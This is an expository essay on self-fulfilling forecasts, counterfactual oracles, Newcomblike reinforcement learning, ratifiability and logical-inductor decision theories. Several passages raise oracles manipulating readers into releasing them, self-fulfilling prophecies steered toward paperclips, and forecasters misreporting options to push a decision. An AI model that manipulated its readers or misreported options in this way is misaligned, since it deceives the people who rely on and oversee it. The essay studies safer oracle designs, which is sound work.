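A forecaster that ignores its own influence can still do harm. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, explored this in *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a powerful machine that learns to minimise prediction error. Its characters discuss whether the machine will start to make self-fulfilling prophecies. John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that by default it would not, because it would treat its own forecasts as just another part of the world and could predict an event without checking whether the prediction would change that event. A stock analyst might rewrite a column until it stays true after publication, but a programmer would have to add that extra step to the machine.

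Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that this depends on the training data. If the data are historical, the machine cannot affect them and gains nothing from finding fixed points. If it forecasts future events and later learns from its errors, training may favour versions that account for their influence. He expected that a learner making random changes until something worked would end up looking for fixed points. In the bank run, however, such a learner would go past the fixed point at 0.9 and announce 1, because that has a lower loss.

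Demski's own comment describes how a machine can reach a fixed point without searching for one. Someone often asks the machine what they will do, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. This makes their behaviour slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, so its next predictions work even better as suggestions, and the person becomes more predictable still. The person doesn't intend this either, but the process selects the predictions that people find easiest to follow.

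In one study in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same choice five times and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted. The system never updated its predictions, but they became more accurate because people adapted to them. Someone who looked only at accuracy could conclude that the system was getting better at prediction.

Vanessa Kosoy's comment gives a mathematical example in which a small asymmetry decides the outcome. In each round, a machine predicts either A or B at random, using its estimated probability of each. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine's model assumes that its predictions have no effect and that the chance of B is the same in every round. When it predicts B in a share x of rounds, B happens in a slightly larger share, x + 0.01(1 − x). It therefore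 keeps raising its estimate of B until it always predicts B, even if B is a disaster. If its estimate started at 50% and each correction raised it to the share of rounds in which B happened, it would take about 390 corrections to pass 99%.

John_Maxwell had offered a prize for an explanation of what could go wrong, and gave it to a commenter called Bunthut. In Bunthut's example, the machine has a crude model of itself as a box that makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. When asked a question, it predicts what the box will answer and what people will then do. Given this model, the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paperclips is correct, so the machine gives it, which makes the model true. In the bank run, a machine that models the box as printing the highest self-fulfilling forecast would print 0.9, and one that models it as printing the lowest would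 print 0.1. Both models would be correct. The choice between fixed points then depends on the machine's model of itself, which accuracy doesn't determine either.

Treutlein and Hudson accept that a stop-gradient oracle can reach a harmful fixed point. They consider it safer than an oracle that maximises its score, provided that the only fixed point is safe or that an arbitrarily chosen one is likely to be safe. The bank run example does not meet this condition, because a newspaper that starts above 0.6 ends up helping to cause runs in nine towns out of ten.

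Two proposals from 2026 take the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts away from the forecaster. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a separate component chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit. It could choose 0.1, for example, because that forecast leads to fewer runs. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* defines an oracle that answers with a set of values, calculated by a rule that leaves it no discretion. If the answer has no effect on the event, the set contains only the usual single estimate. But when several very different forecasts are self-fulfilling, a set that covers them all gives a depositor little help in deciding whether to withdraw.

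### Counterfactual oracles

Another approach is to score the oracle only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed this method for an oracle so capable that it might manipulate its readers into releasing it. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw determines whether people will see the answer. With a small probability, they never see it, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever it said, and people read the answer after the oracle has been shut down.

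The oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so readers cannot affect its score. Its best answer is the probability of the event given that the answer stays hidden. This probability does not depend on the answer, so there is no feedback loop and no set of fixed points to choose from. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram in which no arrow leads to the oracle's reward from the world where people read the answer.

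The newspaper's random announcements let it learn about the prediction map f or moved it from one basin to another. Randomly hiding a counterfactual oracle's answers instead makes its score independent of f, because it is scored only on hidden answers, which can't affect the outcome. Suppose 40% of banks suffer runs when the newspaper prints nothing. The oracle would answer 0.4. If the newspaper printed that, runs would fall to 35.5%. A forecaster that learned from this would lower its forecast and eventually reach 0.1, but the oracle gets no feedback on printed forecasts, so it would keep answering 0.4.

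Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public prediction, the companies earned between 0 and 25. After a public prediction, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise earn 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a prediction of 6, and its self-fulfilling prediction would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on public ones, where even a perfect counterfactual oracle would have a mean squared error of about 19.

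Learning is slow because only hidden forecasts give feedback. If the newspaper hides 1% of its forecasts, it needs roughly 38,000 towns to estimate a run probability of 40% to within five percentage points. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version in which forecasts are hidden only in the oracle's planning model, so people can read all the real ones. The oracle's forecasts then depend on how well it can model a world without those forecasts.

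The questions must also be chosen carefully. An oracle's answer about whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors would test the treatment even when that answer is hidden. People also must not ask a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer has been hidden. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would bring back the loop between forecast and outcome. The same problem could arise without a second oracle if hiding a forecast alarmed readers who were used to seeing one every day.

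### What the reader no longer learns

A counterfactual forecast does not give the probability of the event once people have read the forecast. A depositor who sees 0.4 in the newspaper wants to know the chance of a run in a town where everyone has seen 0.4. That chance is 35.5%, but the oracle has no reason to calculate it.

This may be just what people want from a warning. In the earlier example of a rescue, the authorities step in whenever the published probability reaches 0.5. If 80% of banks would suffer runs without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle answers 0.8. The authorities then rescue the bank, and the probability of a run falls to 0.2. The warning was accurate about what would have happened without it, and it was useful because it led to the rescue. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* argues that predictions of future risks should defeat themselves in this way.

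But the authorities can't tell from a warning which response would work. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* suggests asking first what would happen if everyone ignored the forecast, and then what would happen if people took a particular action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* studies how to score such answers. The forecaster gives a separate forecast for each action, and the forecaster's score depends on the one for the action people actually take.

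If the actions are the numbers the newspaper could print, the forecaster reports the whole map f, and the newspaper can choose 0.1 because it wants fewer runs. But if the newspaper always prints 0.1, nobody tests what the forecaster said about 0.9. A forecaster that wants a particular decision could therefore misreport the options it expects people to reject. Random decisions can address this problem (see "Agents that choose among their own self-fulfilling beliefs").

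## Learning to act when the payoff depends on being predicted

Readers respond to a forecast after seeing it, but other drivers respond to a self-driving car partly based on what they already expect it to do. They base that expectation on how such cars usually drive, so one unusual manoeuvre does not change it. A car that learns by trying single manoeuvres therefore finds out how well each works given its current reputation, but not what would happen if that reputation changed.

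The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the $1 million in the opaque box if they expected one-boxing, or left it empty if they expected two-boxing.

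### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how a learning agent behaves when its payoff depends on being predicted. The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process, they can also depend directly on the policy. This process has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a discount factor and two functions. T(s, a, π) gives the next state, and R(s, a, s′, π) gives the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a. Both functions may involve chance.

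Their version of Newcomb's problem has a single state. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to one-box with probability x, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability x.

| Probability of one-boxing (x) | One-boxing pays on average | Two-boxing pays on average | The policy earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |
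| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Whatever x is, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing. But the policy yields 5 + 5x, so the best policy is to one-box every time.

This conflict arises because the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action will come up. If the predictor instead foresaw the action itself with 90% accuracy, one-boxing would earn an average reward of 9 and two-boxing only 6, even when the agent was just experimenting. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard learning methods would learn to one-box. They consider their own version more realistic for AI systems, because an AI system can choose at random while its source code reveals the probabilities.

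### Why endless exploration rules out settling on one-boxing

Value-based learners, such as Q-learning agents, mostly take the action with the highest estimated value. Let q(a, π) be the true expected value of action a while the agent follows policy π. A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest q(a, π). Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner that never stops exploring, but explores less and less often, can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy.

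Suppose the learner's policy converges to some π. If T and R change continuously with the policy, and the learner tries every action infinitely often with suitable learning rates, its estimates converge to q(a, π). If an action is worse than the best one under π, its estimate eventually stays below the best estimate by at least half the true difference. If the learner also becomes greedy over time, its probability of taking that action falls to zero, so π assigns the action zero probability.

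The policy of always one-boxing fails this test. When x is close to 1, the agent's occasional trials of two-boxing yield a reward of about 15, compared with 10 for one-boxing. If the agent then switches to two-boxing all the time, the predictor stops filling the opaque box and the reward falls to 5. Trials of one-boxing now yield nothing, so the agent has no reason to switch back. Two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, and so the only one the agent can settle on, although its reward is half that of one-boxing.

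Suppose a one-boxer believes that taking both boxes would yield less than 10. The belief is false for any single round, and a few trials will refute it, even though a policy of always taking both boxes does yield less than 10. Exploration therefore makes one-boxing, the better policy, unstable by correcting a false belief about a single action.

If the agent eventually stops experimenting, one-boxing can last. Its estimates then have to be accurate only for actions it takes infinitely often. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy it converges to must be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the actions the policy takes have the same true value. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable because it takes only one action in each state. An agent that starts out one-boxing and stops experimenting early enough may therefore earn 10 forever.

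Some optimal policies fail even the weaker test. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, an agent takes the first of two actions with probability x. The second action pays −100(x − ½)², and the first always pays 1 more. The best policy has x = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. Because the first action pays more, a learner that keeps exploring cannot stay at this policy. It can settle only on always taking the first action, which earns −24.

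### One-boxing most of the time without settling on it

A learner that never converges can do better than the theorem might suggest. Suppose an agent estimates each action's value by averaging all past rewards from that action, and takes the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time. If it starts out one-boxing, its occasional two-boxing yields 14.5 on average, and two-boxing soon has the higher estimate. The agent switches, but the predictor sees the new policy at once, so two-boxing now yields only 5.5 on average. After a few such rewards, the estimate for two-boxing drops and the agent goes back to one-boxing.

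In the long run, this agent prefers one-boxing in about 94% of rounds and earns about 9.5 per round. If its exploration rate falls slowly towards zero, the share of rounds in which it one-boxes approaches 100%. Its policy never converges, because it keeps switching briefly to two-boxing. An identical agent that starts out two-boxing will stick with it, because it earns only 0.5 when it tries one-boxing.

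Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies are consistent with this. They prove that if exploration dies out and the action frequencies converge, every action with a positive frequency must give the same reward when the agent always takes it. One-boxing gives 10 and two-boxing 5, so the agent cannot settle into a fixed mix of the two. But two-boxing may have a frequency of zero, even though it looks better whenever a one-boxer tries it, because its reward is so low once the agent adopts it.

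### A randomised trial of careful driving

Bell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Suppose a company has its cars choose at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive style. Other drivers cannot tell which style a car is using, so they treat it the same either way. The company would presumably find that careful days have fewer accidents, and that this outweighs the longer journeys.

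If the company then has all its cars drive carefully every day, other drivers will learn that these cars rarely take risks. Those drivers may cut in front of the cars or refuse to give way, as drivers reportedly already do with cautious self-driving cars. Journeys then take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

Giving careful driving the payoffs of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and aggressive driving those of one-boxing, shows how badly this could go. In a trial that uses each style half the time, careful days score 10 and aggressive days score 5. If the company responds by always driving carefully, its score falls to 5, below the trial's average of 7.5. Always driving aggressively would have scored 10. Bell and colleagues' point is that the trial measures the difference between two actions under one reputation. They do not argue that real cars should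 drive aggressively, and they expect most real situations to be only partly Newcomblike.

To compare policies, the company would have to randomise by city instead of by day, and keep each city's cars on one policy until local drivers had adjusted. That would take far longer and expose everyone in some cities to the worse policy.

### Playing against a copy

Exploration may also leave an agent with several policies it could settle on. In a coordination game that Bell and colleagues use, two players get 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The agent's opponent acts as a copy of the agent would, using the same policy but drawing its action separately. If the policy chooses a with probability p, the agent's expected payoff is 2p for choosing a and 1 − p for choosing b.

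These are equal when p is ⅓, so there are three strongly ratifiable policies: always a, always b, and a mixture that chooses a with probability ⅓. They earn 2, 1 and ⅔ respectively. More generally, a policy is ratifiable against a copy in a symmetric game exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it.

When p is above ⅓, action a has the higher payoff and learning raises p. When p is below ⅓, b has the higher payoff and learning lowers p. The mixture at ⅓ is therefore a repelling fixed point, like the newspaper's forecast of 0.6. An agent that starts with p at 0.5 moves towards a, while one that starts at 0.3 moves towards b and ends up with half the payoff.

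An agent that has settled on b will not learn to switch to a by exploring single actions. If it chooses b 95% of the time, so does its copy, and a trial of a yields only 0.1 on average. Action a would look better only if the agent raised its probability of choosing it above ⅓, which would change its copy's behaviour too.

### Policies that never settle

Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that every Newcomblike decision process in which T and R are continuous has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. But a learner may be unable to reach such a policy.

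In *Death in Damascus*, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted which city he will choose and will wait for him there. Bell and colleagues give the man a reward of 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him, and let Death choose each city with the same probability as the man. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which earns 5 on average and is also optimal.

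An ε-greedy learner with a low exploration rate never chooses evenly between the cities, so it cannot converge. Death usually waits in the city the learner prefers, so that city soon looks worse and the learner switches preference. If the learner averages all past rewards, it eventually spends half its time in each city, as the optimal policy does. But Death responds to the learner's current policy, so a learner that goes to its preferred city 95% of the time earns only 0.95 per round.

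Softmax learners can mix evenly, and in simulations they often converged. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, which earns about 6.7 and is also optimal. The temperature in round n was n^(−h), so a larger h meant faster cooling. A run counted as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds, since always going to Aleppo would pay only 5. Learners that cooled slowly enough converged reliably. To check a sharp bend in the success rate at h = 0.5, the researchers ran 510,000 simulations for each of several values from 0.5 to 0.55, compared with 20,000 for most values.

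Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, in which three actions form a cycle and the reward for each includes the current probability of the next. When all three probabilities are above ¼, each action's reward also includes a bonus proportional to its own probability. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. But suppose the first action's probability rises to 34% and the others fall to 33%. The rewards are then about 2.05, 2.00 and 2.01, so the learner chooses the first action even more often and moves further from the even mixture. They prove that a softmax learner that explores forever while its temperature falls to zero almost surely never converges on this problem.

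They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent uses the agent's own probabilities and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In five runs, the policy of a softmax learner with temperature 1/log t in round t did not appear to settle. In another five runs, an ε-greedy learner with an exploration rate of 0.01 moved between actions in ever longer cycles.

A learner does better in this game if it fails to converge. The only ratifiable policy chooses each action a third of the time and loses 3 per round on average. A learner that plays the action it currently rates highest 99% of the time nearly always draws with its copy, and loses only about 0.09 per round on average.

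### Whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable

Philosophers disagree about whether learning to two-box is a mistake. In the original problem, the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. The argument for two-boxing is that the boxes' contents are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more. Causal decision theory, on which acts are evaluated by their effects, recommends two-boxing. Evidential decision theory, on which acts are evaluated by how good the news of them would be, is usually taken to recommend one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a partial reconciliation, in which it is rational to become disposed to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself is irrational.

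Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor relies on statistical patterns among people, the chooser should take both boxes. Neal holds that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the chooser's thoughts. Choosers then cannot tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. Since the simulated choice determines what goes into the box, even causal decision theory recommends taking only that box.

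Neal's participants choose only once, after the predictor has examined them. In Bell and colleagues' version, the designer of a learning agent can choose its policy before the predictor fills any boxes, and that policy causes the prediction. A causal decision theorist could therefore build an agent that one-boxes and still hold that two-boxing would pay more in each individual choice.

Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability to make evidential decision theory recommend two-boxing. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) uses a formal definition in which an act is ratifiable if, given that the person chooses it, no alternative has a higher expected utility. One-boxing isn't ratifiable, because anyone who expects to one-box also expects a million dollars in the opaque box, and would gain by taking the other box too. According to *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*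 (Halpern 2018), William Harper seems to have thought that people should always choose ratifiable acts. Skyrms thinks they should do so only in some situations, and Halpern also rejects the general requirement. Halpern agrees with James Joyce that a person should take the best act according to causal decision theory, even if they regret it afterwards.

Skyrms had earlier found cases in which the only ratifiable act is plainly a bad one. Schwarz illustrates the problem in *Back to ratificationism?* with a person who can open a black box, open a white box, or open neither and receive one cent. If a predictor expects the person to open the black box, it puts $2 in that box and $1 million in the white one. If it expects the person to open the white box, it puts $1 in that box and $1,000 in the black one. If it expects the person to open neither, it leaves both empty. Opening neither is the only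 ratifiable act, yet opening either box would almost certainly yield at least a dollar.

Schwarz's solution is to count being undecided between the boxes as an option. If the predictor fills the boxes according to the person's probabilities, a ratifiable mixture opens the white box about 99.9% of the time and is worth about $999. Schwarz proposes choosing the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility given that the person chooses it, which favours this mixture over the one cent. The same rule would choose a over b in the coordination game, whereas the option a value-based learner settles on depends on where it starts.

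Even this rule earns less than opening each box half the time, which would yield about $250,000 on average from the same predictor. That policy is not ratifiable, because under it the white box is worth about $500,000 and the black one only $501. A value-based learner would start opening the white box more often and lose most of the money.

Exploration at least stops such a learner from settling for the one cent. If its policy opens the black box once in a million rounds, the predictor puts a million dollars in the white box just as often. Opening the white box then pays a dollar on average, a hundred times as much as opening neither.

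There may also be no ratifiable option. Halpern proves that one always exists if randomising carries no penalty and is not evidence about the state of the world. In one of his examples, a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes they expect a person not to choose, so an even mixture is ratifiable. But if the predictor always puts the money in the red box for anyone who randomises, no choice is ratifiable. A person who randomises would do better to take the red box, while a person who settles on either box would do better with the other. This predictor responds abruptly to even the slightest randomising, and Bell and colleagues' continuity condition excludes such jumps.

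### Agents that compare whole policies

A learner can find the best policy in Newcomb's problem if it assigns values to policies instead of actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners converge to the policy with the highest average reward among those they consider. An agent that knows exactly how the predictor works can calculate these averages without running trials.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that learns to act when its payoff depends on being predicted (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). The agent is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that cannot assign a reliable probability to every possibility. It keeps a set of hypotheses, calculates each policy's expected reward under each hypothesis, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

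In Aryal and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing and nothing otherwise. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, a predictor with accuracy k (between 0.5 and 1) predicts one-boxing with probability x(2k − 1) + 1 − k. Always one-boxing therefore earns 10k on average and always two-boxing earns 11 − 10k, which are equal when k is 0.55. With a 90% accurate predictor, one-boxing earns 9 and two-boxing earns 2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 0.55, two-boxed when it was below, and earned the best possible average. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach found optimal policies in *Death in Damascus*, its asymmetric version and the coordination game.

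The researchers gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its beliefs never changed, so it did not learn any of this. With no uncertainty about the environment, the worst-case expected reward is the same as the ordinary expected reward, so any agent that compared policies by expected reward would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore supports evaluating policies instead of actions, but gives no evidence that infra-Bayesian agents can discover by exploration how a predictor responds to them.

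Aryal and colleagues tested worst-case reasoning on bandits that do not respond to the agent's policy. One arm gave a reward of 1 on 70% of pulls and the other on 30%, but in risky worlds the first arm occasionally lost the agent 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6. A Bayesian agent that correctly believed 99% of worlds were risky did equally well, but one that believed only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610. Thompson sampling lowered this only to about 595.

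When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs and 1.6 for one that used Thompson sampling.

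## Exploration in decision theories built on logical induction

Aryal and colleagues told their agent how accurate the predictor was. An agent could in principle work this out by reasoning about the programs around it, including its own. But if it learns from its own program which action it will take, it has to evaluate the other actions knowing that it will not take them.

### Why an agent that can predict itself needs to explore

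*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the problem with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $5. To evaluate the $10, it would normally compute the probability of each outcome given that it takes the $10, which means dividing by the probability of taking it. That probability is zero, so the calculation gives 0/0, and the agent could believe anything about what happens if it takes the $10.

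An agent that relies on proofs can also go wrong, by proving that taking the $10 would get it nothing. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields x and taking the $10 yields y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get 5, and if I take the $10, I get 0". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

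Like the newspaper's forecast of 0.9, P is true as a statement of logic whenever the agent acts on it. But it is false as a belief about what would happen if the agent took the $10, and taking the $10 once would refute it.

A little doubt about its own behaviour does not help the agent. Suppose it always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to end badly, because a damaged agent would make other mistakes too, so it keeps going left. Demski and Garrabrant suggest making the agent actually take every action now and then, at moments it cannot predict. If it knew when it was not exploring, it could treat its earlier trials as a separate case and learn nothing from them.

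### A market in mathematical statements

To be uncertain about its own program, an agent needs probabilities for statements it has not yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gets these probabilities from a simulated market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, written Pₙ, serves as the statement's probability. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction keeps publishing theorems.

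The traders are all the strategies that a computer can generate in polynomial time, provided that their orders vary continuously with the prices. The market is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a market exists by giving an algorithm that sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined orders roughly cancel out.

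Prices in this market reflect patterns long before anyone proves them. If no fast method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows, because traders could profit from any lasting bias. The market can also price statements about its own prices, or about the output of an agent that consults it. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

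The market alone does not ensure that the agent takes the $10. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, one trader starts with most of the money and makes a conditional bet that taking the $10 would turn out badly. The trader gets a refund if the agent doesn't take the $10. Because the bet makes the $10 look bad, the agent takes the $5, and the trader can repeat the bet every day without losing anything. A reply to the post notes that a modified market could handle this example, because it is easy to prove what each bill is worth. But the example stands for harder problems, in which the agent has to generalise from experience.

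### Exploring when the market does not expect it

The agent's program has no coin to toss, but it can use the market to produce trials that the market cannot predict. For each day n, let Sₙ be a statement that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below ε:

Sₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε.

Gödel's diagonal lemma, a standard tool of logic, makes it possible to write such statements. Suppose ε is 0.01. If the price were clearly below 1 cent, Sₙ would be true and each share would pay $1, so traders would buy. If the price were clearly above 1 cent, Sₙ would be false and traders would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to ε. It ends up so close to 1 cent that traders cannot tell which side it is on, and Sₙ is true on about 1% of days. (Strictly, the running share of true statements comes arbitrarily close to 1% again and again, but there may be long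 streaks in between.)

On days when Sₙ is true, the agent explores by taking the action to which the market assigns the lowest probability, given that the agent explores. Every action therefore keeps a positive probability, which avoids the 0/0 problem. The agent also takes the $10 often enough that the rich trader loses its bets.

Earlier, a learner that tested an arm with probability 1/t in round t was sure to keep testing it. Here, lowering ε to 1/n on day n is not enough, because the rates on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on add up to only 1. A trader can keep the price of Sₙ just above 1/n on all of those days by buying a share each time, for about $1 in total. The agent then never explores on those days, and a false belief about them can persist. To prevent this, the agent has to explore infinitely often on every set of days that a fast program can pick out. It can do so even while the overall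 fraction of days on which it explores falls to zero.

### LIEDT and LICDT

Abram Demski compares two agents that explore in this way. When they are not exploring, they choose as follows, where U is the payoff:

- LIEDT, short for logical inductor evidential decision theory, takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action, E(U | action).
- LICDT, its causal counterpart, takes the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action while exploring, E(U | action and exploring).

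LICDT treats its exploration as a randomised trial, which is supposed to remove any correlation between its action and the rest of the world. If the payoff depends only on the action, and no two actions pay the same, both agents learn to take the best action except when they explore, so they take the $10.

In Demski's version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor uses the same market as the agent, LIEDT, and fills the opaque box in proportion to the price of "the agent one-boxes". If that price is p, two-boxing pays 10p and one-boxing pays 10p − 1. LIEDT can look up p, so p is the same known number whichever action it considers. Exploration keeps both conditional expectations well defined, so the market learns that two-boxing always pays 1 more. LIEDT therefore two-boxes except when it explores, and earns close to 0, while an agent that reliably one-boxed would earn 9.

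Evidential decision theory usually recommends one-boxing, but LIEDT already knows its own tendencies as well as the predictor does, so its action gives it no further evidence about the box. It therefore ends up with a ratifiable policy, as the value-based learners in the previous section do. If the predictor foresees the action itself, LIEDT and LICDT both learn to one-box, just as those learners do.

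XOR blackmail causes trouble for LICDT. In 1% of rounds, a disaster happens and the agent loses 2, whatever it does. A blackmailer can predict both the disaster and what the agent will do. He sends a letter demanding a payment of 1 if either the disaster will happen or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

| | No disaster (99% of rounds) | Disaster (1% of rounds) | Average loss |
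|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets a letter, loses 1 | Gets no letter, loses 2 | 1.01 |
| Agent that would refuse | Gets no letter, loses 0 | Gets a letter, loses 2 | 0.02 |

In the rounds where LICDT got a letter and explored, it lost 1 and saw no disaster whenever it paid, but lost 2 and saw a disaster whenever it refused. It learns from these rounds to pay, although paying never prevents a disaster. A randomised trial can separate causes from correlations only if nothing else in the situation depends on the random outcome. Here the blackmailer foresees even the random choices, so the disaster looks like an effect of refusing.

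### Acting at random and acting reliably

Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly, but taking it reliably may have other effects. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A theft that the applicant commits as a rare random experiment might go unpredicted and unpunished. An applicant who learned from this to steal regularly would not get the job.

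The same thing happens to LIEDT in a prisoner's dilemma against an imitator. In the earlier version, two cooperators get 0.5 each and two defectors get 0.2 each, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the imitator uses the same market and cooperates with the probability the market assigns to LIEDT cooperating. If LIEDT starts out cooperating 99% of the time, its rare defections earn about 0.79 on average, compared with about 0.50 for cooperating, because the imitator cannot predict when they will happen. LIEDT therefore switches to defecting, the imitator does the same, and both end up with about 0.2.

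*Predictable Exploration* proposes that the agent explore in a way others can predict, so that it learns what happens when they expect the action. But if the agent's own market can also predict the exploration, the 0/0 problem returns. And in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that predictably cooperates gives the other player an opportunity to defect.

The agent can solve the second problem by exploring policies instead of actions. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. If the margin is five percentage points, a player who always defects against NicerBot earns 0.23 on average, while one who always cooperates earns 0.5. If the agent sometimes plays as NicerBot, and the other player can see and understand this, the agent will find that the other player cooperates. Two NicerBots raise each other's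 probability of cooperating until both always cooperate.

This repair depends on the opponent. LIEDT and LICDT defect even against NicerBot, because they treat its probability of cooperating as fixed. A shrewder opponent does best by cooperating only 95% of the time, which earns 0.515. It could also refuse to cooperate until the agent tried a more generous policy, which would train the agent to accept worse terms.

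### Agent Simulates Predictor

Demski's agent avoids the first problem by using the market as it stood on some early day to choose a policy, which then determines how the agent uses the market's later prices. The early market cannot predict when this choice will be exploratory, but anyone who runs the market for longer can predict it.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies this to Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more time to think than the predictor. Suppose the agent can run the market for a million days and the predictor only for a thousand. The agent can calculate exactly what the predictor put in the box, so LIEDT treats the contents as fixed and two-boxes. The predictor learns to expect this and leaves the box empty. Exploration does not help, because the predictor cannot tell when the agent will explore.

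If the agent instead chooses its policy on day 14, the predictor can work out which policy it chose. The agent does not yet know then what is in the box, but it can learn that one-boxing policies go with full boxes, so it chooses to one-box. In XOR blackmail, it likewise compares an average loss of 1.01 for paying with 0.02 for refusing, and chooses to refuse.

The drawback is that no principle determines which early day to choose. If the day is too early, the market's beliefs are still poor, and if it is too late, the agent already knows what is in the box. One suggestion is to use the logarithm of the number of days available, which is where the 14 comes from, but an agent with a million days would then base its most important choice on two weeks of trading. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out another difficulty. The later market knows which actions the agent will not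 take, so an agent that compares actions using its later, better beliefs faces the 0/0 problem again.

### Doing what one is sure not to do

A simpler way to explore is to take any action whose probability falls below ε. Agents that rely on proofs use a strict form of this rule, called the chicken rule, which makes them take any action they can prove they will not take. This blocks the spurious proof about the $10 bill, since an agent that proved it would not take the $10 would take it. If the agent's logic is consistent, it never has to apply the rule.

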